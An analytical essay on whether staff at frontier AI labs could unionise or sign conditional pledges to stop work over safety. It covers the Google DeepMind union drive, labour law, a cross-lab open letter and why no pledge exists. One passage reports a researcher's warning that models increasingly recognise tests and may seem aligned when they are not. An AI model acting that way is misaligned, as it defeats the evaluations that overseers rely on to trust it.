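The size of the majority in a strike vote is a poor guide to whether workers will strike. In June 2023, 97 per cent of the Teamsters who voted at the delivery company UPS authorised a strike. The union reached a deal in July, and none of the 340,000 workers walked out. That August, 97 per cent of voting members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) at Ford, General Motors and Stellantis also authorised a strike, which began in September. The UAW at first called out only about 13,000 of its roughly 150,000 members at the three companies, and added more plants when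 talks stalled.

A strike vote helps in bargaining because the employer learns how many people are angry enough to say they would stop work, and can settle before anyone loses pay. Because members know this, someone who would hate to strike may still vote yes to help the negotiators, much as a researcher might sign a pledge that seems unlikely to take effect. Employers can therefore discount the vote. But a union has more reason to avoid bluffing than people who sign a one-off pledge, because it will face the same employer again in a few years, and managers will remember if half the members ignored the last strike call.

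### The drive at Google DeepMind

CWU's *Google Workers* traces the two unions' joint campaign at Google UK to the company's redundancies in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising WIRED's reporting, dates the start of the push at DeepMind to February 2025, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons.

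The 98 per cent vote in May 2026 included only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) gives the percentage but not the number of voters, so the result could represent 50 people or 500. Google replied that at that stage there had been "no vote to unionize".

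The union members wanted an ethics body, the right to refuse projects, and the return of Google's old promise on weapons and surveillance. On 19 May management turned down voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas. The talks achieved little. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to people who wanted a union and people who didn't.

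On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the CAC. WIRED put the unit at roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office, so the figures may cover slightly different groups. The organisers expected a ballot in the coming months. On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon but gave no date, and no ballot had taken place by early December.

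The new rules could easily change the outcome. If 601 of the 1,200 vote, the union can win with 301 votes, a quarter of the office, where the old 40 per cent rule would have required 480. The voters will probably have to use paper. According to Morgan Lewis' *UK advances trade union balloting reforms* (2026), the government's new electronic voting rules cover strike ballots but not recognition ballots, which the government plans to add during 2027.

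Winning the ballot wouldn't give staff a right to refuse military work. Steinhorn reports that Google's management argues staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The company is largely right about what the law would force it to discuss. The unions' own petition asks for bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but the unions would have to persuade or pressure it.

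British law may not protect a strike for that purpose, because it protects strikes only over matters such as pay, working conditions and the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

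DeepMind staff are asking for something very like that term. On this reasoning, striking for a personal right to refuse projects would be legally safer than striking to make Google cancel its Pentagon deal, but it would still carry risk. In a 1982 shipping case, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated quarrel into a dispute about working conditions just by demanding that the employer write the issue into contracts.

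### Alexander's case for unions

In a November 2026 essay, Scott Alexander urged employees of AI companies to unionise. This fits his view that worried people should stay at the more careful labs, because they can use a union without leaving. A company whose staff refuse some piece of work can say that a competitor will do it instead. *Can “Superintelligence” Researcher Unions Decentralize AI Power?* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports Alexander's argument that this excuse is weaker if employees at enough companies unionise and refuse together.

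His answer depends on unions at frontier labs, and none exists yet. DeepMind's would be the first, and its organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff were becoming more open to organising, partly because of how the company concentrates power, but also thought that people there were unusually devoted to their chief executive. The same employee believed that Americans in the field worry more about human extinction than about military contracts. Unions at different labs could therefore start with quite different demands.

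An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *Unions for AI safety?*, prompted a debate about the idea. One commenter, who had discussed it with a few people at labs, doubted that staff are more cautious than their bosses, suggesting that many researchers may want faster progress because the work excites them or because they own shares. The poster replied that unions have a long tradition of slowing or stopping work for safety, and knew of none that had put acceleration first. The commenter answered that workers usually act over dangers to themselves, and much less often over harms such as carbon pollution that fall mostly on others.

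Two cases suggest that a union would do what most of its members wanted, which may not be what safety advocates hope for. OpenAI's staff organised in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, not to make the company more cautious, while the DeepMind drive is largely about harm to strangers.

The commenter also noted that cautious people tend to leave less cautious companies, so the labs that most need restraint may have the fewest staff who would vote for it. Hiring managers might also reject applicants who seemed likely to slow the company down. Another participant asked how a union could honestly recruit people who didn't believe in extinction risk if its main purpose was to prevent extinction. A union could recruit them over pay or job security, but would then have to spend much of its effort on those issues.

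Sources also disagree about how much power tech workers still have. JS Tan, a writer interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), says they lost much of their individual bargaining power after 2022. Higher interest rates made employers less generous, and some companies used layoffs to get rid of teams such as those working on AI ethics. That seems true of the industry in general but less true of leading AI researchers. People at DeepMind told Steinhorn that the company had made no layoffs in years and worried a great deal about losing staff. They wanted to organise before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too.

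### Protection, money and staying power

American employers may not fire people for signing a union card, and British ones may not dismiss people for joining an official, lawful strike. An American company that illegally fires a worker usually has to reinstate them with back pay, but often only after years of legal proceedings. American employers can also permanently replace people who strike over pay, even though they can't fire them.

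A private pledge can also have legal protection, because American law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the US Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore. Researchers who stopped work over the risk a model posed to the public would have a weaker claim, and those who resigned would have given up their jobs anyway.

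Unions build strike funds from years of members' dues, so they don't need to find a donor in a hurry. The UAW had about $825 million before its 2023 strike and paid strikers $500 a week. At that rate, a researcher losing $30,000 over a three-month stoppage would receive about $6,500, less than a quarter of the loss.

Unions also survive individuals losing interest or changing jobs, because a recognised union represents whoever holds the job next. British unions now also have a right to ask to enter workplaces to recruit, which the organiser of a private pledge does not. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that Google would let Prospect, a union outside the DeepMind application, recruit at its UK offices.

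### Managers, rivals and safety policy

American law excludes supervisors from bargaining units. A supervisor is roughly anyone with real authority to hire, discipline or direct other employees. That could rule out people who lead safety teams, including the two at Anthropic who publicly supported Coxon. A pledge, by contrast, can include anyone its organiser likes. In Britain managers can join a union and belong to a bargaining unit, though the Wikimedia case shows that their inclusion can be disputed.

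It is even harder for workers at different companies to act together. Unions normally win recognition from one employer at a time. British unions lose their legal protection if they call a strike in support of another company's staff, and American law restricts strikes aimed at employers other than the strikers' own. A single conditional pledge can cover all five invented labs, but its signers may have little legal protection when they act.

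An American employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but it can generally refuse to discuss what it makes. A union may raise the subject but cannot lawfully strike to force an agreement on it. So staff could probably bargain over whether a researcher can decline a project without punishment, but they would struggle to make the company negotiate over when it releases a model.

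Once a union has a contract, it usually promises not to strike until the contract expires. That could make a red-line trigger useless, because if the lab crossed the line in the first year of a three-year contract, members might have to keep working for two more. A federal law lets employees leave work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions", but it refers to conditions at their place of work, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that endangered everyone else. Lab staff who wanted to keep the option of stopping work would need to negotiate an exception to the no-strike promise before they signed.

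Unions can also partly get around the limits on joint action by having their contracts expire on the same date. After its 2023 strike, the UAW set its new contracts with the three carmakers to expire on 30 April 2028 and urged other unions to choose the same date. Each union could then strike its own employer, over its own demands, at the same time as the others. Unions at several AI labs could do the same, but only after each had won recognition and a first contract, which took the New York Times staff more than three years.

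## Why no such pledge has been widely adopted

As of early December 2026, no conditional pledge to resign or stop work over AI safety appears to have any public signatures at a frontier lab. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 to get their chief executive back, and DeepMind's union members have only talked about research strikes. A few friends may have made such a pledge privately, but outsiders couldn't know.

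Nobody seems to have offered lab researchers such a pledge, so they have not had the chance to refuse one. Some explanations concern why researchers would refuse to sign, and others concern why nobody has asked them. Nobody appears to have surveyed lab staff on either question. The best evidence is a letter that many of them signed and what some have said in public or to reporters.

### What lab staff have been willing to sign

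In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several labs warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" that work. The number of signers rose from 1,134 at the launch on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) to 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and more than 1,300 by September (Nolan).

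The signers came mostly from four companies. The counts below are from akrolsmir (2026), in a launch-day copy of the signatory list also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The percentages are Andrew Trask's, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and use a slightly later count:

| Company | Signers in the launch-day copy | Estimated share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
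| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – |

Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and they include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among researchers could be considerably higher. Even so, this letter would have failed a version of the May 2026 proposal's test that required 100 people at every lab, because Meta fell short and, as Mowshowitz noted, xAI was conspicuously missing.

Employees who signed were also agreeing with their bosses. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The letter is therefore good evidence that staff at rival labs can act together when signing carries little risk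 and their employers approve, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if signing were risky or their employers objected.

Mowshowitz attributes much of the support to careful wording. The drafters asked for preparations to slow down without saying whether to slow down now. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and they didn't spell out the threat to human survival. He thinks they said about as much as they could without losing signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, called this "softpedaling" and complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity.

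Someone drafting a pledge has less room for this kind of compromise, because a promise to stop work for three months means much the same to everyone who makes it, while a sentence about emerging risks can mean different things to the people who sign it.

### Disagreement about the danger and the remedy

Signers' comments, published with the letter or soon afterwards, show how little they had to agree on to sign it. At OpenAI, one signer wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, who works on the company's long-term strategy, didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Leo Gao compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". At most two of these four sound likely to sign a pledge to stop work, and even they were writing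 about companies and countries rather than themselves.

By the autumn, worry at the leading labs had grown, but staff still disagreed about the remedy. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could ever be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

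These positions call for different red lines. Someone who fears what the public would do with a model might pledge to stop work if the company releases it. That pledge would be useless to a colleague who thinks the danger begins in training, because a lab that kept its best models internal would never trigger the pledge. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same thing: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

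AI models are making such a pledge harder to draft. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who warned in September that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. He expected them to seem aligned even when they weren't. If he is right, a red line based on test results might not be crossed even when the danger was greatest.

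A participation trigger avoids the argument over red lines, but signers still have to agree that a stoppage is a good idea. They don't need to agree closely on the odds of disaster. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave AI a 5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who thought a three-month stoppage would help could justify it with either that figure or Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent.

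Mills' report is the strongest recent evidence that many lab employees are frightened, but it isn't a survey. Her sources included people outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist. Nobody can tell from it whether a tenth or half of the researchers want training to stop.

### The case for working from inside

Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who backed Jacob Coxon's warning while remaining at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon had described the same distrust of rivals among Anthropic's staff. Someone who shares that distrust will hesitate to weaken their own lab, a concern Scott Alexander also raised in the SURA dispute.

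One participant in an older forum debate guessed that if criticism drove out only the researchers who worried about AI, it would slow development by 1 per cent and reduce the field's awareness of the risks by 10 per cent. Someone who expected a similar result might refuse to resign even alongside hundreds of others.

Staff can also point to results they achieved without leaving. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, according to Curi. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind the decision. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois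 and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. OpenAI itself said its policy positions depend mainly on how fast its technology is advancing.

These are real concessions, if employees did win them, but they concern donations and legislation. A stoppage would interfere with model training, which matters far more to the company than either.

Executives have also given worried staff reasons to wait. Wright reported that shortly after Anthropic listed its shares in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A researcher who believes these promises may see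 no need for a pledge. Many evidently don't believe them, since employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Employees who believe they can do more good from inside a lab have a much stronger reason to reject resigning than to reject a temporary work stoppage, but nobody seems to have offered a stoppage pledge to the people most likely to prefer it.

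### Fear of exposure

In the launch-day copy of the July letter, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24 per cent) withheld their names from the public, even though senior people at their companies had signed openly. In February, about half of the first 450 signers of a letter by Google and OpenAI staff opposing the Pentagon's demands were anonymous. The higher share in February would be expected if people hide their names more often when their employer might object. But the two letters drew on different companies, and some signers may have wanted to hide from strangers online rather than from their managers.

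OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October gave employees a more concrete reason to worry. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

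In an internal memo and a public statement, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three maintained that the company had punished them for being outspoken (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what the two sides have published.

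The dismissals could deter a pledge organiser whichever account is right. An organiser would have to talk to people at rival labs and might need to discuss what each company was building. A lab could treat those conversations as mishandling sensitive information, even if it didn't object to anyone's opinions. Still, the dismissals happened in October 2026, more than three years after lab staff could first have organised a pledge. Hubinger and Marks also criticised the industry openly in September, and there is no sign that Anthropic punished them.

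Good secrecy would reduce the risk for signers, though an employer could still find some of them in the ways described earlier. It would protect the organiser less, because the organiser has to approach the first few people.

### Shares and visas

Most of the commentary on lab employees treats unvested shares as the main reason they won't walk out. An older forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, applies a similar argument to companies. It predicts that researchers who advance capabilities would resist a pause, and the backlash could be as large as when OpenAI's board fired Altman. These researchers often have the most status and the longest-standing connections within a lab, and rivals would be glad to hire them. A commenter added that a pause would greatly reduce the value of shares in future profits, and advised labs to pay people mainly in money that would keep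 its value. The post's argument is based on incentives rather than firsthand knowledge, as its author admitted to knowing almost nothing about how the labs are run internally.

A walkout could also lower the price of employees' vested shares. A researcher with $2 million in vested shares would lose $200,000 if a walkout cut the price by 10 per cent, whether or not she joined it. That gives her a reason to hope the pledge fails and perhaps to talk colleagues out of signing.

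Anthropic's listing probably made this effect stronger, since employees can now see every day what their shares are worth. Companies that go public usually bar staff from selling for some months. If Anthropic's staff are under such a restriction, resigning wouldn't lift it, and they would normally keep their vested shares. The restriction would therefore give them a strong reason not to hurt the share price before they could sell, but little extra reason to stay in their jobs. Any such restriction would have begun in November, so it can't explain why nobody had organised a pledge by October.

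If unvested shares were the main obstacle, a pledge should be easiest to start where shares vest quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large pay packages, some of which they could turn into cash within months. There is no sign of a pledge at either company, and each had fewer signers on the July letter than Anthropic or OpenAI. This counts against the explanation, but only weakly, because people at Google and Meta may be less worried. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity there vested, so unvested shares don't keep everyone from leaving, though he also held stock in OpenAI.

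Shares also explain why employees avoid resigning better than they explain why employees avoid a short stoppage. Someone on approved leave would usually keep their job and resume vesting afterwards, while someone who walked out against company policy might lose both their job and their unvested shares.

Visa dependence affects fewer people, but more severely, since losing a job can mean having to leave the country. The May 2026 proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some of those people are now citizens or permanent residents. There is no public figure for how many frontier lab employees depend on their employer for a visa.

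Suppose that a lab has 400 researchers and that the 160 who depend on such visas won't sign. A pledge that needs 100 signers would then have to persuade 42 per cent of the remaining 240, rather than 25 per cent of all 400. Visas could therefore prevent a pledge from reaching its threshold, but they can't explain why citizens haven't started one, unless the people who would have organised it are on visas.

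### Doubts that a walkout would work

A researcher might agree with a pledge's aim and still expect it to fail. Earlier campaigns strongly suggest that many signers would back out, but there is little evidence that lab employees have considered this. The Anthropic researcher who considered quitting in 2025 had a more basic doubt, about whether enough people at other labs felt the same.

The July letter should have reduced that doubt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need ways to coordinate. The letter showed employees that more than a thousand colleagues at rival labs shared at least some of their concern, but four months later there was still no pledge. This is slight evidence against the idea that the main obstacle is researchers not knowing one another's views, although employees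 could not tell from the letter who would actually stop work.

Researchers may also suspect that the labs could do without them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, Axios reported. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* had earlier predicted that AI able to improve itself would let a lab keep operating after its more ethical staff left. But writing code is only part of research, and in October Curi still described the best researchers as being in extraordinarily short supply. An OpenAI investor told her that AI companies' chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep top talent.

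There is no good evidence that researchers feel too easily replaced by AI to sign. If they expect to become replaceable soon, they have a reason to organise now, while their absence would still hurt the labs. Automation is therefore a poor explanation for inaction so far, though it could become a good one within a year or two.

China comes up more often in public. According to Axios, American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give Chinese developers the lead. The signers of the July letter asked for an international effort, and Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that an agreement between the US and China would be enough to start with. A researcher who thinks only governments can get China to slow down too may think a staff pledge is pointless.

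Nobody has organised even a pledge limited to Western labs or to a single company, so reluctance at Alibaba or DeepSeek can't be the main explanation. Western researchers may be unwilling to sign because they believe China would race ahead, but that is a separate obstacle, and an organiser would need different terms to address it.

### The missing organiser

On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers in California authorised a strike. They guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce but work for staffing agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The following week, Coxon, acting alone, announced his resignation from Anthropic.

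The guards were in dispute over their employers' labour practices, so their vote doesn't show that researchers would strike over a danger to the public. But their union, SEIU-United Service Workers West, could put a question to thousands of people at several companies' offices and count the answers. No organisation does this for frontier researchers. The person who wrote the May 2026 proposal couldn't lead it at the time, and Spartacus, the conditional-commitment platform, was short of money.

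The July letter complicates this explanation. Its organisers gathered more than 1,100 signatures from rival companies by launch day and handled anonymous signers, so the skills and contacts exist. But they chose to ask for something employers would support. They may have thought a pledge would attract very few people, or considered a walkout a bad idea. Either way, the lack of an organiser is partly a result of the other obstacles, because capable people don't usually spend a year preparing a pledge they expect their colleagues to reject.

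The lack of an organizer is the only obstacle that everyone can observe directly. Without someone to choose the terms, check signers and ask people to join, there would be no pledge even if half the researchers at every lab were willing to sign.

### Which explanations matter most

The ranking below gives more weight to reasons that staff have stated or shown through their actions than to reasons that commentators infer from incentives. It gives less weight to obstacles that an organiser could avoid by choosing different terms for the pledge.

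| Explanation, most important first | What it explains | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No organiser | Failure to organise | Documented, since nobody appears to have opened a pledge | A well-run pledge opens and hardly anyone signs |
| Disagreement about the danger and the remedy | Both | Documented in signers' comments and Mills' interviews | Most staff accept the same terms in a survey but still won't sign |
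| Belief in working from inside | Mostly refusal to sign | Documented in public statements by staff | People who hold it also reject pledges that let them keep their jobs |
| Fear of exposure | Both | Partly documented, through anonymous signatures and the fired researchers' letter | A pledge with trusted secrecy attracts no more people than an open one |
| Shares | Refusal to sign | Mostly inferred from how labs pay | People whose shares have vested are no more willing to sign |
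| Visas | Refusal by some staff | The rules are documented, but their effect is inferred | Citizens are no more willing than visa holders |
| Doubt about follow-through | Refusal to sign | Mostly inferred | Deposits or a final confirmation round make no difference to willingness |
| Reluctance at Chinese labs | Failure of a worldwide pledge | Inferred | Researchers there sign in large numbers when they can do so safely |
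| Ease of replacing staff | Refusal to sign | Inferred | People with rare skills are no more willing than anyone else |

The order of the middle rows is uncertain. Shares could easily belong above fear of exposure, because employees may be reluctant to tell a reporter that they stay for the money, but can say without embarrassment that they hope to do good from inside. A confidential survey could test this by offering employees several versions of a pledge, some that replaced lost shares and others that let them keep their jobs. If replacing the shares doubled the number willing to sign, shares would belong near the top.
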